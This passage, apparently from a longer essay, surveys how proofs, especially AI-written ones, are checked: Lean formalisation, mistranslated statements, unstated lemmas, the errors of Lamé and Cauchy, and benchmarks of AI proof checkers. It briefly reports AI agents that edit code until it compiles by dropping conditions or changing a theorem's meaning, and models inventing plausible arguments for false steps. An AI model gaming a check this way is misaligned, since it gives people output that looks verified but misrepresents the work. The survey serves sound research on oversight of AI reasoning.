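The Riemann proof shows that a checker doesn't need the competence to produce an argument when every inference in it is explicit. A kernel can't find a proof in number theory or even produce the next line of one. It can confirm a stated line only because the producer has already reduced the reasons to applications of fixed rules, which leaves the checker no reasoning to reconstruct. This reduction makes the proof much longer.

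A failed check is also easier to interpret than a person's failure to prove a step. In Sutherland's tests, the checker lean4lean failed to finish five of the 175,187 files. It reported that it had reached its default limit on computing steps, and all five passed once he raised the limit. An outdated version of con-leche reported that it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, rather than that the proof contained an error.

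Arguments in ordinary language gain these advantages only if someone first writes a formal version whose statement matches what people meant.

### Statements that compile but mean something else

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems get the statement wrong. The systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks in analysis, topology and algebra into Lean, without proofs. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled translations.

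Every system produced some translations that compiled but failed the test. The gap between the compile rate and the pass rate ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points, although a small gap could mean that a system rarely produced anything that compiled. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages, had the largest gap. Of its 198 translations that compiled, 131 passed. People read the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were mistranslations, so at least 27% of the statements that compiled meant something different from the textbook.

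The error messages accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of statements that failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps editing until the code compiles can remove a condition or change what the theorem is about.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it had produced itself without tools. A closer review classified only 4 of the 54 rejected translations as mistakes, so most of the rejections were the judge's errors. Textbook statements are fairly easy to translate, though, because Mathlib already contains many of the definitions they need. A research theorem may need thousands of lines of new definitions.

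A producer who wants to mislead can also hide an error in very little space. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a fake version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For whole numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis used this to make the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernels in the test correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true.

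People don't always agree on what counts as a faithful statement either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations. In one case they disagreed about whether a property counted as stated when Lean's definitions supplied it automatically. Checking the statement is much less work for the reader than checking the whole proof, but it still requires judgement.

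### When the formal proof is a different proof

Writing a formal version of a proof used to require long training. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formalise a paper. This makes mechanical checking available to many more mathematicians, but it creates another possible mismatch, because the AI may prove the right theorem by a different route from the paper's.

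*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. One is finding any Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem, using the written proof as a guide. The other is translating the written argument faithfully, step by step. Finding a Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument is right, because the AI may have repaired a broken step or gone around it. The paper reports that in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

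Resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, provably harder than deciding whether programs halt. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often a good translator will fail on an ordinary paper.

For step labels, the mismatch between formal and written proofs matters more than the general theorem. If a formal proof takes a different route from the written argument, it confirms the conclusion but leaves the written steps unlabelled. Multiplying 83 by 97 similarly confirms a factorisation of 8051 without checking the steps used to find it. To label the written steps, someone who understands both proofs still has to show that each formal step corresponds to a written one. Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no written proof.

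### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, philosophers who work on mathematics and AI, argue that such a release lacks what makes a proof valuable, because mathematicians must be able to grasp a proof and share its ideas. A proof also gives readers reasons to believe the theorem that don't rest on anybody's word, since in principle they can go through it themselves, which nobody can do with 17 million lines of code.

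Tanswell and Berg (2025) take a stricter view of proofs written by language models. They argue that such proofs can't provide properly mathematical justification, even when a computer verifies them or a human checks them.

De Toffoli and Duede had each already published part of a reply. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree that an opaque model's output alone is a poor basis for mathematical knowledge, but argue that people can overcome this by running it through a proof checker that automates human forms of reasoning. They compare this to the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem in the 1970s, in which the program carried out reasoning that people already understood. De Toffoli (2024), in *Proofs for a Price*, stresses that mathematicians make mistakes when checking proofs and need help.

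This reply seems right about correctness. Someone who accepts the Riemann proof doesn't have to take Claude's or Alpöge's word for it. They can read the kernel's rules and rerun the check on their own hardware. Most people will rely on others to have done so, but mathematicians also rely on one another for long proofs outside their own fields.

The reply does not address the complaint about understanding. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) treats understanding as a goal of mathematics in its own right, beyond justified belief in true statements. Soon after the release, Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett).

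Work on an explanation began at once. Within days, a group at Anthropic working with Claude had cut the code to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used several AI models to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. Rubinstein (2026) states in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide does not yet prove the theorem. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright, and it still relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs.

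## Unstated lemmas in steps called obvious

An unstated lemma is a claim that a step needs but the writer neither states nor proves. Unlike Rubinstein's guide, most written proofs don't list the statements they leave unproved. The writer skips whatever seems obvious, so a reader who wants to check a step has to work out what the writer skipped.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, offers a way to locate such claims. Sun sorts everything that a step depends on into three sets:

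- Γ contains what the text supplies, such as earlier results, definitions and assumptions still in force.
- Σ contains substantial facts from outside the text, such as published theorems.
- T contains trivial background, such as the rules of arithmetic.

A step that asserts a is valid if there are true statements to put in these sets that together entail a:

Γ, Σ, T ⊢ a

Sun's example is the usual proof that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 = a/b in lowest terms, then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. For the last step, Γ contains "a² is even" and "a is a whole number", and Σ contains "a whole number whose square is even is itself even". A later step replaces a with 2k to get 2b² = 4k². Σ is empty for that step because it needs only substitution and arithmetic.

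In Sun's version, the writer states without proof that only even numbers have even squares, and many writers would leave this fact out. Whether that counts as a gap depends on where the reader draws the line between Σ and T, and Sun allows that line to move. A mathematician would treat the fact as background, but a schoolchild might have to prove it, for instance by showing that the square of an odd number 2k + 1 is 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd.

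### Filling a gap is producing

Sun's definition requires only that suitable statements exist. When the writer leaves one out, the checker has to find it, prove it or find an existing proof, and confirm that it applies. A more careful writer would have done this work and written it down.

A checker can also easily guess the wrong unstated lemma. Suppose a proof says "3 divides n × n, so 3 divides n". A checker might take the rule to be "any number that divides n × n divides n" and reject the step, because 4 divides 2 × 2 but not 2. But the step is correct, because the writer was relying on the narrower rule that if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. A checker can also make the opposite mistake, accepting a step because they found a valid reason for it when the writer's own reason was invalid.

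### When 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

The step "a divides bc and shares no factor with b, so a divides c" is always valid for whole numbers. For example, 4 divides 9 × 20 and shares no factor with 9 (apart from 1 and −1, which don't count), so 4 divides 20.

The unstated reason is that if a and b share no factor greater than 1, there are whole numbers u and v, possibly negative, such that ua + vb = 1. For example, if a = 4 and b = 9, then u = −2 and v = 1 work. Multiplying the equation by c gives uac + vbc = c. Since a divides bc, it divides both terms on the left, so it divides c.

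Now let the letters stand for numbers of the form x + y√−5, where x and y are whole numbers. People can add and multiply these in the ordinary way, as long as they remember that the square of √−5 is −5. Then

(1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) = 1 + 5 = 6 = 2 × 3.

Take a = 2, b = 1 + √−5 and c = 1 − √−5. Then a divides bc, which is 6. But a doesn't divide c, because half of c is ½ − ½√−5, whose coefficients aren't whole numbers.

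We still have to check that 2 and 1 + √−5 share no factor other than 1 and −1. Define the size of x + y√−5, where x and y are whole numbers, as x² + 5y². Multiplying two of these numbers multiplies their sizes. The size of 2 is 4 and the size of 1 + √−5 is 6, so the size of any shared factor must divide both 4 and 6, which leaves 1 or 2. No whole numbers x and y make x² + 5y² equal to 2, and only 1 and −1 have size 1. So the two numbers share no other factor, and the step fails.

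The lemma from the proof about √2 fails here too. The square of 1 + √−5 is −4 + 2√−5, which equals 2(−2 + √−5), but 2 doesn't divide 1 + √−5.

This algebra isn't hard to follow, but a checker would look for it only after suspecting the step. The sentence is the same in both number systems, and anyone who learned the rule for whole numbers has always seen it work.

### Lamé's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

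On 1 March 1847 the French mathematician Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lamé took n to be an odd prime and used a complex number r with rⁿ = 1 to split the left side into n factors:

xⁿ + yⁿ = (x + y)(x + ry)(x + r²y) … (x + rⁿ⁻¹y)

The product of these factors is zⁿ, an nth power. Lamé argued that if the factors have nothing in common, each of them must be an nth power as well. That is true of positive whole numbers. For example, 4 and 9 share no factor, their product is the square 36, and both are squares. But it can fail elsewhere. Among the numbers x + y√−5,

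(2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) = 9 = 3².

The two factors on the left have nothing in common, yet neither is a square, or even a square times −1.

Joseph Liouville, whom Lamé had credited with suggesting the use of complex numbers, spoke next. He objected that Lamé's step needed the new numbers to factor into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do, and that Lamé hadn't proved this. Augustin-Louis Cauchy was more hopeful, and he and Lamé spent the following weeks trying to fill the gap. On 24 May Liouville read out a letter from the German mathematician Ernst Kummer, who had shown three years earlier that unique factorisation can fail. Unique factorisation holds for every prime n up to 19 and fails at 23, so anyone who had tested only the smaller primes would have found nothing wrong.

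Liouville only had to see that the proof needed the missing lemma and that Lamé hadn't supplied it. He didn't have to know that the lemma was false. This required less skill than Kummer's work, but it still took one of the leading mathematicians in France to do it, and Cauchy, who was at least as eminent, did not think the gap was fatal.

### How mathematicians deal with missing reasons

A checker who rejected every step with a missing reason would have rejected Lamé's proof at once, along with most correct published proofs. In practice, mathematicians checking a proof supply many of the missing reasons themselves.

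Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, had eight research mathematicians think aloud while judging arguments in number theory, a field none of them researched. Four arguments came from an earlier study of students, and four were at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. Of the 225 assertions they judged, the mathematicians accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and couldn't settle 6. They accepted the other 77 after hesitating and then finding a reason to.

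| How the mathematician settled the doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| A sub-proof, complete apart from presentation | 15 |
| An informal reason | 33 |
| Examples | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

One of the assertions was that a number which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 can't be a perfect square. One mathematician squared 2k + 1, got 4(k² + k) + 1, and saw that odd squares leave remainder 1. Another squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, noticed that the remainders were always 0 or 1, then tried 24 and accepted the claim. In two cases a single example was enough. Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have seen how to turn their examples into proofs, or may have been content with a high degree of confidence. They also used their knowledge of numbers to choose which examples to try, so even checking by example drew on mathematical skill.

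That skill wasn't always enough. Four of the eight couldn't determine whether one assertion was justified in a valid proof adapted from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, although one of them called the proof "probably valid". They had at most 45 minutes for all four of the harder arguments, less time than a referee would have.

The eight mathematicians disagreed most over a five-line argument that goes from "n × n = 3x" to "3 divides n". All eight identified the missing theorem about primes, and none doubted it. Yet two called the argument valid, five called it invalid, and one said it depended on what the student who wrote it had already been taught. One of the five reasoned that nobody would give this exercise to students who already knew the theorem. So a checker can fill a gap correctly and still not know whether to call the step valid.

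Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found similar disagreement when they asked a larger sample, 109 research-active mathematicians, about a single argument in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident. Those who accepted it usually still did after reading a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. This suggests that many of them were applying a different standard rather than just overlooking something.

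Mathematicians do agree about some arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% accepted two textbook-style proofs and rejected an argument based only on examples. The respondents split over a computer-assisted proof, which 62% accepted, and a purely visual one, which 39% accepted. So mathematicians often agree on what a writer may omit from an ordinary proof, but not always, as the calculus argument shows.

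Readers also rely on trust in the author to fill gaps. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, describe how mathematicians give a respected author the benefit of the doubt on an unclear step, either working harder to justify it or, if they lack the expertise, assuming that it is right. In a survey of 54 mathematicians who had refereed papers, 39% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a submitted proof because they trusted its author, and 41% disagreed. Such trust may be reasonable towards a colleague with a long record of careful work, but it is a poor basis for step labels, which are meant to show whether the producer's reasoning deserves trust.

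### Critical errors and justification gaps

Graders often separate steps that are wrong from steps that lack support. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built this distinction into a system for solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In one prompt, they instruct a model to check a solution step by step and classify each flaw it finds.

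A critical error breaks the chain of reasoning. An example is concluding that A − C > B − D because A > B and C > D, which fails when A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 0. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete. The checker ignores everything that relies on a critical error, but when it finds a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues.

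The prompt forbids the checker to fill the gaps itself. The system sends the checker's list of issues back to the producer, which revises the solution, and accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks. The system solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three leading models of the time. Leaving the producer to fill the gaps would suit a weaker checker, but Huang and Yang didn't test that, since the same model played both parts. They also didn't measure the checker's accuracy, though their impression was that it seldom missed critical errors but sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would count.

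Whether a step is a justification gap or a critical error can depend on a fact that the checker doesn't have. On 1 March 1847 Liouville could fairly have called Lamé's step a justification gap. After Kummer's letter, the same step counted as a critical error. Like Liouville in March, a weaker checker will often be able to see that a reason is missing but not whether one exists.

The results of checking a proof depend heavily on how strictly the checker treats gaps. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tested a small Qwen model on 204 competition proofs using several grading prompts. With a lenient prompt, it passed 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it passed were correct. With a strict prompt, taken from the Gemini version of Huang and Yang's system, it passed 87%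 of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it passed were correct.

Training the model on proofs graded by people raised that last figure from 23% to 54% for a third prompt. But when Mahdavi and colleagues used problems with known answers, the share of correct answers among the solutions the model passed barely changed, from 60% before training to 63% after. They suspect that the model had mainly learned to recognise faults of style, such as missing justifications, rather than to judge the mathematics better. Such a checker would flag Lamé's step, but it would just as readily flag a gap that any textbook could fill.

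### Sun's twenty-one proofs

Sun tested the three-part scheme on proofs from First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set research problems for AI systems. Checking the answers has been a large part of the work. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of its second round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

The test set contained 21 AI-written proofs that experts had already judged. Eleven were valid, nine of them by the AI research agent Aletheia and two by OpenAI's systems. The other ten contained serious flaws.

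Sun's checker was an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It split a proof into steps, marked them all as open, and tried to expand each one, listing which steps were open, verified or flawed. It could search the web, but it could mark a step as verified only if every outside fact in it had a proof or a precise source. It was not allowed to replace the writer's inference with a different one. To call a step flawed, the agent had to identify a specific problem, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and then try to overturn its own finding. It rejected a proof if it confirmed a flaw or made no progress for five rounds in a row.

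Sun compared the agent with three simpler checkers based on the same model. Two judged the whole proof, one of them with instructions to be strict and go sentence by sentence. For the third, Sun split the proof into sentences but didn't ask for the three sets. Each checker judged every proof three times, and the table gives the averages. A checker got credit on a flawed proof only if it also located an error.

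| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, whole proof, strict | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, split into sentences | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent accepted no flawed proof in these trials, but it judged no more proofs correctly than the checker that only worked through the sentences. By listing the three sets, the agent caught one more flawed proof but also rejected one more valid one, which is weak evidence for that part of the method. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a single prompt that asked for "any flaws or nontrivial gaps", though Sun suspects that it may have seen First Proof material in training.

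All three simpler checkers accepted 7A, a flawed Aletheia proof about Euler characteristics. A polyhedron's Euler characteristic is its number of corners minus edges plus faces. If one finite shape covers another twice over, it has twice as many of each, so its Euler characteristic is also twice as large. The proof applied this rule to infinite shapes, where it can fail, much as Lamé had used a familiar rule outside the setting where it holds.

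Sun ran the agent ten more times on a shortened version of this proof. It rejected the proof nine times and accepted it once, after marking the flawed step as valid without checking it carefully. For some of the rejections it gave a bad reason, objecting that the step contradicted earlier statements, which is supposed to happen in a proof by contradiction like this one.

The three valid proofs that the agent failed to verify depended on conventions. One, known as 7B, was about semisimple Lie groups, which describe certain continuous symmetries. Specialists working on this problem assume, without saying so, that such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them faithfully. Some of these groups aren't linear under the general definition, so the agent refused to assume linearity. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem required the matrix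 to be positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on the diagonal, but specialists assume that in practice there are none. The agent's objection was reasonable for the problem as written, and Sun attributes all three rejections partly to ambiguities in the test set.

When Sun supplied the assumption about linearity and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent verified 7B. Even with this help, checking the proof was close to doing the mathematics. According to the log, the agent narrowed many open steps down to two missing facts, found support for one in a published theorem, and had to build a four-part argument for the other from related results. It also wrongly declared a step flawed after comparing it with a theorem about a different construction, then retracted the claim. The study doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was weaker than the systems that wrote the proofs, so we can't determine from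 it how a weaker checker would do.

### Gaps that a weaker checker can close

A weaker checker can fill a gap by looking up the missing fact if it has a standard statement and its conditions are easy to test. For "3 divides n × n, so 3 divides n", the checker can find the theorem in a textbook and then only has to confirm that 3 is prime and n is a whole number. Lookup works badly when the checker doesn't know what to search for. Kummer's result had been in print since 1844, but nobody at the Academy seems to have known of it in March 1847. Lookup is also risky when the conditions are subtle. A checker who looks up the rule about Euler characteristics and misses the word "finite" will pass the flawed step with more confidence than before.

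Routine calculation is safer if the checker can tell what to calculate. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, note that proofs full of computation are harder to check but less likely to omit small, important steps. They add that an expert may prefer the most compressed proof because they can fill in what is missing, while a novice needs the detail. A weaker checker may therefore do better with a long, computational proof than with a compressed one.

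An unstated convention requires no calculation or proof, but a checker can't discover it by reasoning. Somebody who knows the field has to tell them what it is.

If the missing lemma needs a new idea, a weaker checker can't close the gap. Trying may make things worse, since a model can invent a plausible argument for a false step. It is better to do as Christiano suggests and send the step back, so that the producer can prove the lemma or rewrite the proof as separate modules with explicit assumptions. But the checker first has to notice that something is missing, and weaker readers often don't. In a study Weber describes, thirteen mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a sound mathematical reason, and most of the students never worked out what principle the steps relied on.

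## Steps that depend on distant parts of the argument

Sometimes a writer states everything a step needs, but pages away from that step. The following short "proof" is supposed to show that the sum of two even numbers is always a multiple of 4.

1. Since a is even, a = 2k for some whole number k.
2. Since b is even, b = 2k for some whole number k.
3. So a + b = 4k.

The claim is false, because 2 + 4 = 6. Line 2 would be fine on its own, and line 3 follows from the two equations. But k already stands for half of a, so using it again for half of b makes a and b equal. The error is easy to spot in three lines. If forty lines separated lines 1 and 2, a checker who looked only at line 2 and the fact that b is even would miss it.

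Reusing a letter is only one way for distant text to spoil a step.

| What the step depends on | A step that looks fine alone | What may have happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What a letter stands for | "b = 2k" | k already stands for half of a |
| An assumption | "n is even, so n² is a multiple of 4" | The writer assumed this for one case, which has ended |
| An earlier choice | "The remainder is below 0.1 here too" | The writer chose n to suit a different x |
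| A list of cases | "This covers every case" | The writer left one out |
| A line that still stands | "Since y = 8/3, x = 14/3" | The writer withdraws y = 8/3 later on |

A step that looks wrong can also be correct because of an assumption stated far from it. For example, "10 + 5 = 3" is false in ordinary arithmetic but true of hours on a 12-hour clock. A check that ignores this context can reject a correct step. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which describes a system for checking equations while a model is still reasoning, lists this problem among its limitations.

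### Cauchy's theorem about continuous sums

In a textbook of 1821, Cauchy claimed that when a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous too. (A function is continuous if its value changes as little as you like when x changes by a small enough amount.) Write s(x) for the whole sum and sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms. In modern notation, the proof goes roughly like this:

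1. Each sₙ is continuous, because it adds up finitely many continuous functions.
2. The remainder, s(x) − sₙ(x), is as small as we like once n is large enough.
3. Choose an n that makes the remainder tiny.
4. If x moves slightly, sₙ(x) changes only slightly, and the remainder is tiny both before and after the move.
5. So s(x) changes only slightly, which means that s is continuous.

In the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + …, for x from 0 to 1, almost everything cancels, so the first n terms add up to sₙ(x) = xⁿ. As n grows, xⁿ shrinks to 0 if x is below 1 but stays at 1 if x equals 1. The sum of the series is therefore 0 for x below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1.

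For x below 1, the size of the remainder is xⁿ. The smallest n that brings it below 0.1 depends heavily on x:

| x | Smallest n |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 |

Line 2 is true because every x has an n that works, but no single n works for every x below 1. For example, with n = 230, the remainder at x = 0.999 is still about 0.79. Line 4 takes an n chosen for one value of x and uses it at another.

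Each line looks correct on its own, but line 4 is wrong because n depends on x, and lines 2 and 3 introduce that dependence without showing it. If line 3 had used n(x) instead of n, a reader would have had a reason to check whether the same n still worked when x changed. The proof is sound for x between 0 and 0.9, because n = 22 works for every x in that range. Mathematicians call this stronger condition uniform convergence.

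In 1826, Niels Henrik Abel published a counterexample to Cauchy's theorem, which was enough to show that something was wrong, but he didn't identify the faulty line. Finding it took another twenty years and required a new concept. George Stokes and Philipp Seidel independently isolated the missing condition in the late 1840s. Historians still disagree about whether Cauchy's notion of convergence already excluded examples like Abel's.

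Checkers of AI reasoning also tend to notice errors late, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A checker that reads forwards may pass a faulty step and blame a later one, where the consequences become visible. Their method tests each step both as a conclusion from what came before and as a premise for what comes next, then examines more closely any step on which the two tests disagree. They report that it locates the first error better than strong existing methods.

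Wang and colleagues also prove that the first of these tests can't substitute for the second. A perfect checker still wouldn't need to read ahead, because a step that follows from the text before it isn't an error. Such a checker would stop at line 4 of Cauchy's proof. Reading ahead helps an imperfect checker, who may pass line 4 and return to it only after seeing that the conclusion fails for xⁿ.

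### Missing cases

Suppose someone claims that n(n − 1) is a multiple of 3 for every whole number n, and argues by cases:

- If n = 3k, then n is a multiple of 3, so n(n − 1) is too.
- If n = 3k + 1, then n − 1 = 3k, so n(n − 1) is again a multiple of 3.

Both cases are correct, but the writer has left out the case n = 3k + 2. For n = 2, the product is 2. A checker couldn't discover the omission by studying either case alone, because neither shows what else is on the list.

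Whether a split into cases is complete depends on the whole list of cases and on every assumption still in force about the thing being split. If an assumption ten pages earlier had restricted n to perfect squares, the same two cases would have been enough, because a square never leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3.

The writer can make the completeness of a list of cases an explicit step by adding "every whole number has the form 3k, 3k + 1 or 3k + 2". A weak checker can confirm that sentence and compare the list with it. A formal proof must include such a step, because the proof-checking program rejects an argument by cases without a proof that at least one of them must hold. But that proof can be the hardest part. The classification of finite simple groups is essentially a claim that a list is complete, and mathematicians needed thousands of pages to prove it.

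Checkers that test proposed answers can miss the absence of other correct answers, which Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls the "completeness blind spot." For example, if a solver divides both sides of x² = 3x by x, the result is x = 3. Substitution confirms that answer, because both sides equal 9, but doesn't show that the solver has lost x = 0. Testing more carefully doesn't help, because the checker can only test the answers it receives.

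The same weakness can remain in systems that use formal proof. Yin points out that in one such system, Lean checks the proof of each step, but a language model writes the statements and so determines which cases they cover. In one of Yin's case studies, a verifier passed all 42 of its unit tests, but the model it was supposed to check then gave it the wrong subproblems.

### DeltaBench and the effect of length

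Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, often including failed attempts and second thoughts. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a test built from 1,236 of these chains. Three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote the chains in response to problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average 4,418 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

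The researchers selected chains that were likely to contain errors. Labelling every step would have been too laborious, so GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per chain, each covering one subtask. People with master's degrees or doctorates then labelled each section as correct or incorrect.

The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, caught 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. The best process reward model caught 30%. Most checkers recognised calculation errors best and strategy errors worst. A calculation error is often visible within a single line, whereas judging a strategy requires knowing where the argument is going.

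General models used as checkers did much worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models, which score the sections in order, were steadier across lengths but worse overall. These checkers are all old, and the longer chains may simply come from harder problems.

Studies from 2026 have found similar declines. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models checked claims against inputs of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens that always included the necessary evidence. Accuracy was typically lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, although two Qwen models did worst at 4,000 and then partly recovered. Since the evidence was always present, the extra text itself seems to have lowered accuracy.

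*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests checkers on the actions of AI agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of the records, accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points, and accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points. A version of Google's Gemini that reasoned before answering stayed relatively stable.

The larger fall arises partly because a checker must pass every correct step before the first error in order to name that error. The careful checker from the earlier example passes 90% of correct steps and catches 70% of wrong ones. If its mistakes are independent, it will correctly name the first error 46% of the time when the error is at step 5 (0.9⁴ × 0.7), but only 9% of the time when it is at step 20 (0.9¹⁹ × 0.7), even though it judges each step equally well in both cases. The fall in accuracy on individual steps is therefore better evidence that length makes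 checking harder.

Long records also contain more distractions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that 50 failed agent runs contained 381 local errors, but only one error per run was critical. Seven advanced models were worse on average at finding the critical error in longer runs.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often make an invalid inference in their own proofs, then reject the same inference when they see it in isolation. The proofs are only a few pages long, so a lack of context space can't explain this inconsistency. The study compares writing a step with judging it and doesn't isolate the effect of text length, but the result suggests that showing a checker less text could help, provided that it sees the relevant part.

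### Checking a step against its premises

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) defines a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps from which a checker can verify it. For each step, a model identifies the premises, then checks the step alone for mathematical errors and the step together with its premises for logical errors. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks any valid step that depends on a faulty one as an "accumulation error".

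Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote the test solutions to school and competition problems, and OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 and disagreed with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

The table shows how often two checkers labelled steps correctly in grade-school solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

| Checker and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with an error of their own | Valid steps built on an error |
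|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier text | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier text | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

When shown less text, both models caught more errors but also rejected more correct steps. Much of the large improvement in the last column comes from a program that now traces the inherited errors, so the model no longer has to detect them.

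The larger models chose premises fairly easily. On the grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises and Llama 3.1 70B found 98%. An extra premise does little harm, but a missing one can make a correct step impossible to verify. Giving the larger models the reference premises instead of their own choices usually made little difference.

The method was much less reliable with a weaker checker, and the weakest checkers gained the least from it on harder problems. Llama 3.1 8B found only 82% of the premises in the competition problems. On solutions with correct answers, its accuracy fell from 91% with all the earlier text to 51% with premises only. Its average over all the competition solutions also fell, from 60% to 55%, though it improved on the grade-school problems. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from choosing the wrong premises and how much from misjudging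 the steps.

These solutions are also much tidier than the long chains in DeltaBench. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people trying to diagnose long chains of thought struggled to connect premises with conclusions when the model had corrected itself, branched off or edited earlier steps.

### What to do with a retracted step

Suppose a model writes the five lines below, makes a mistake in line 2, and corrects it in line 4. Four labelling rules give four different results.

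| Line | Stop at the first error | Everything after an error is wrong | Wrong until corrected | Judge by the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 2(y + 2) + y = 10 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. So 3y + 2 = 10. | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 3. So y = 8/3. | no label | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 4. No, 2 × 2 is 4, so 3y + 4 = 10. | no label | wrong | correct | correct |
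| 5. So y = 2. | no label | wrong | correct | correct |

Lightman and colleagues mostly used the first rule, and Uesato and colleagues used the second. Both rules suit solutions that never recover from a mistake. The third rule comes from *Beyond the First Error* by Yang, He and colleagues (2025), which uses "error propagation" for the spread of a mistake and "error cessation" for its end.

Yang and colleagues showed why the choice matters by testing three existing process reward models on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. Every step was correct in the first set, while solutions in the second contained errors that the producer later fixed. The best reward model accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. For the other two, acceptance fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Reward models like these penalise a producer for errors it has already corrected.

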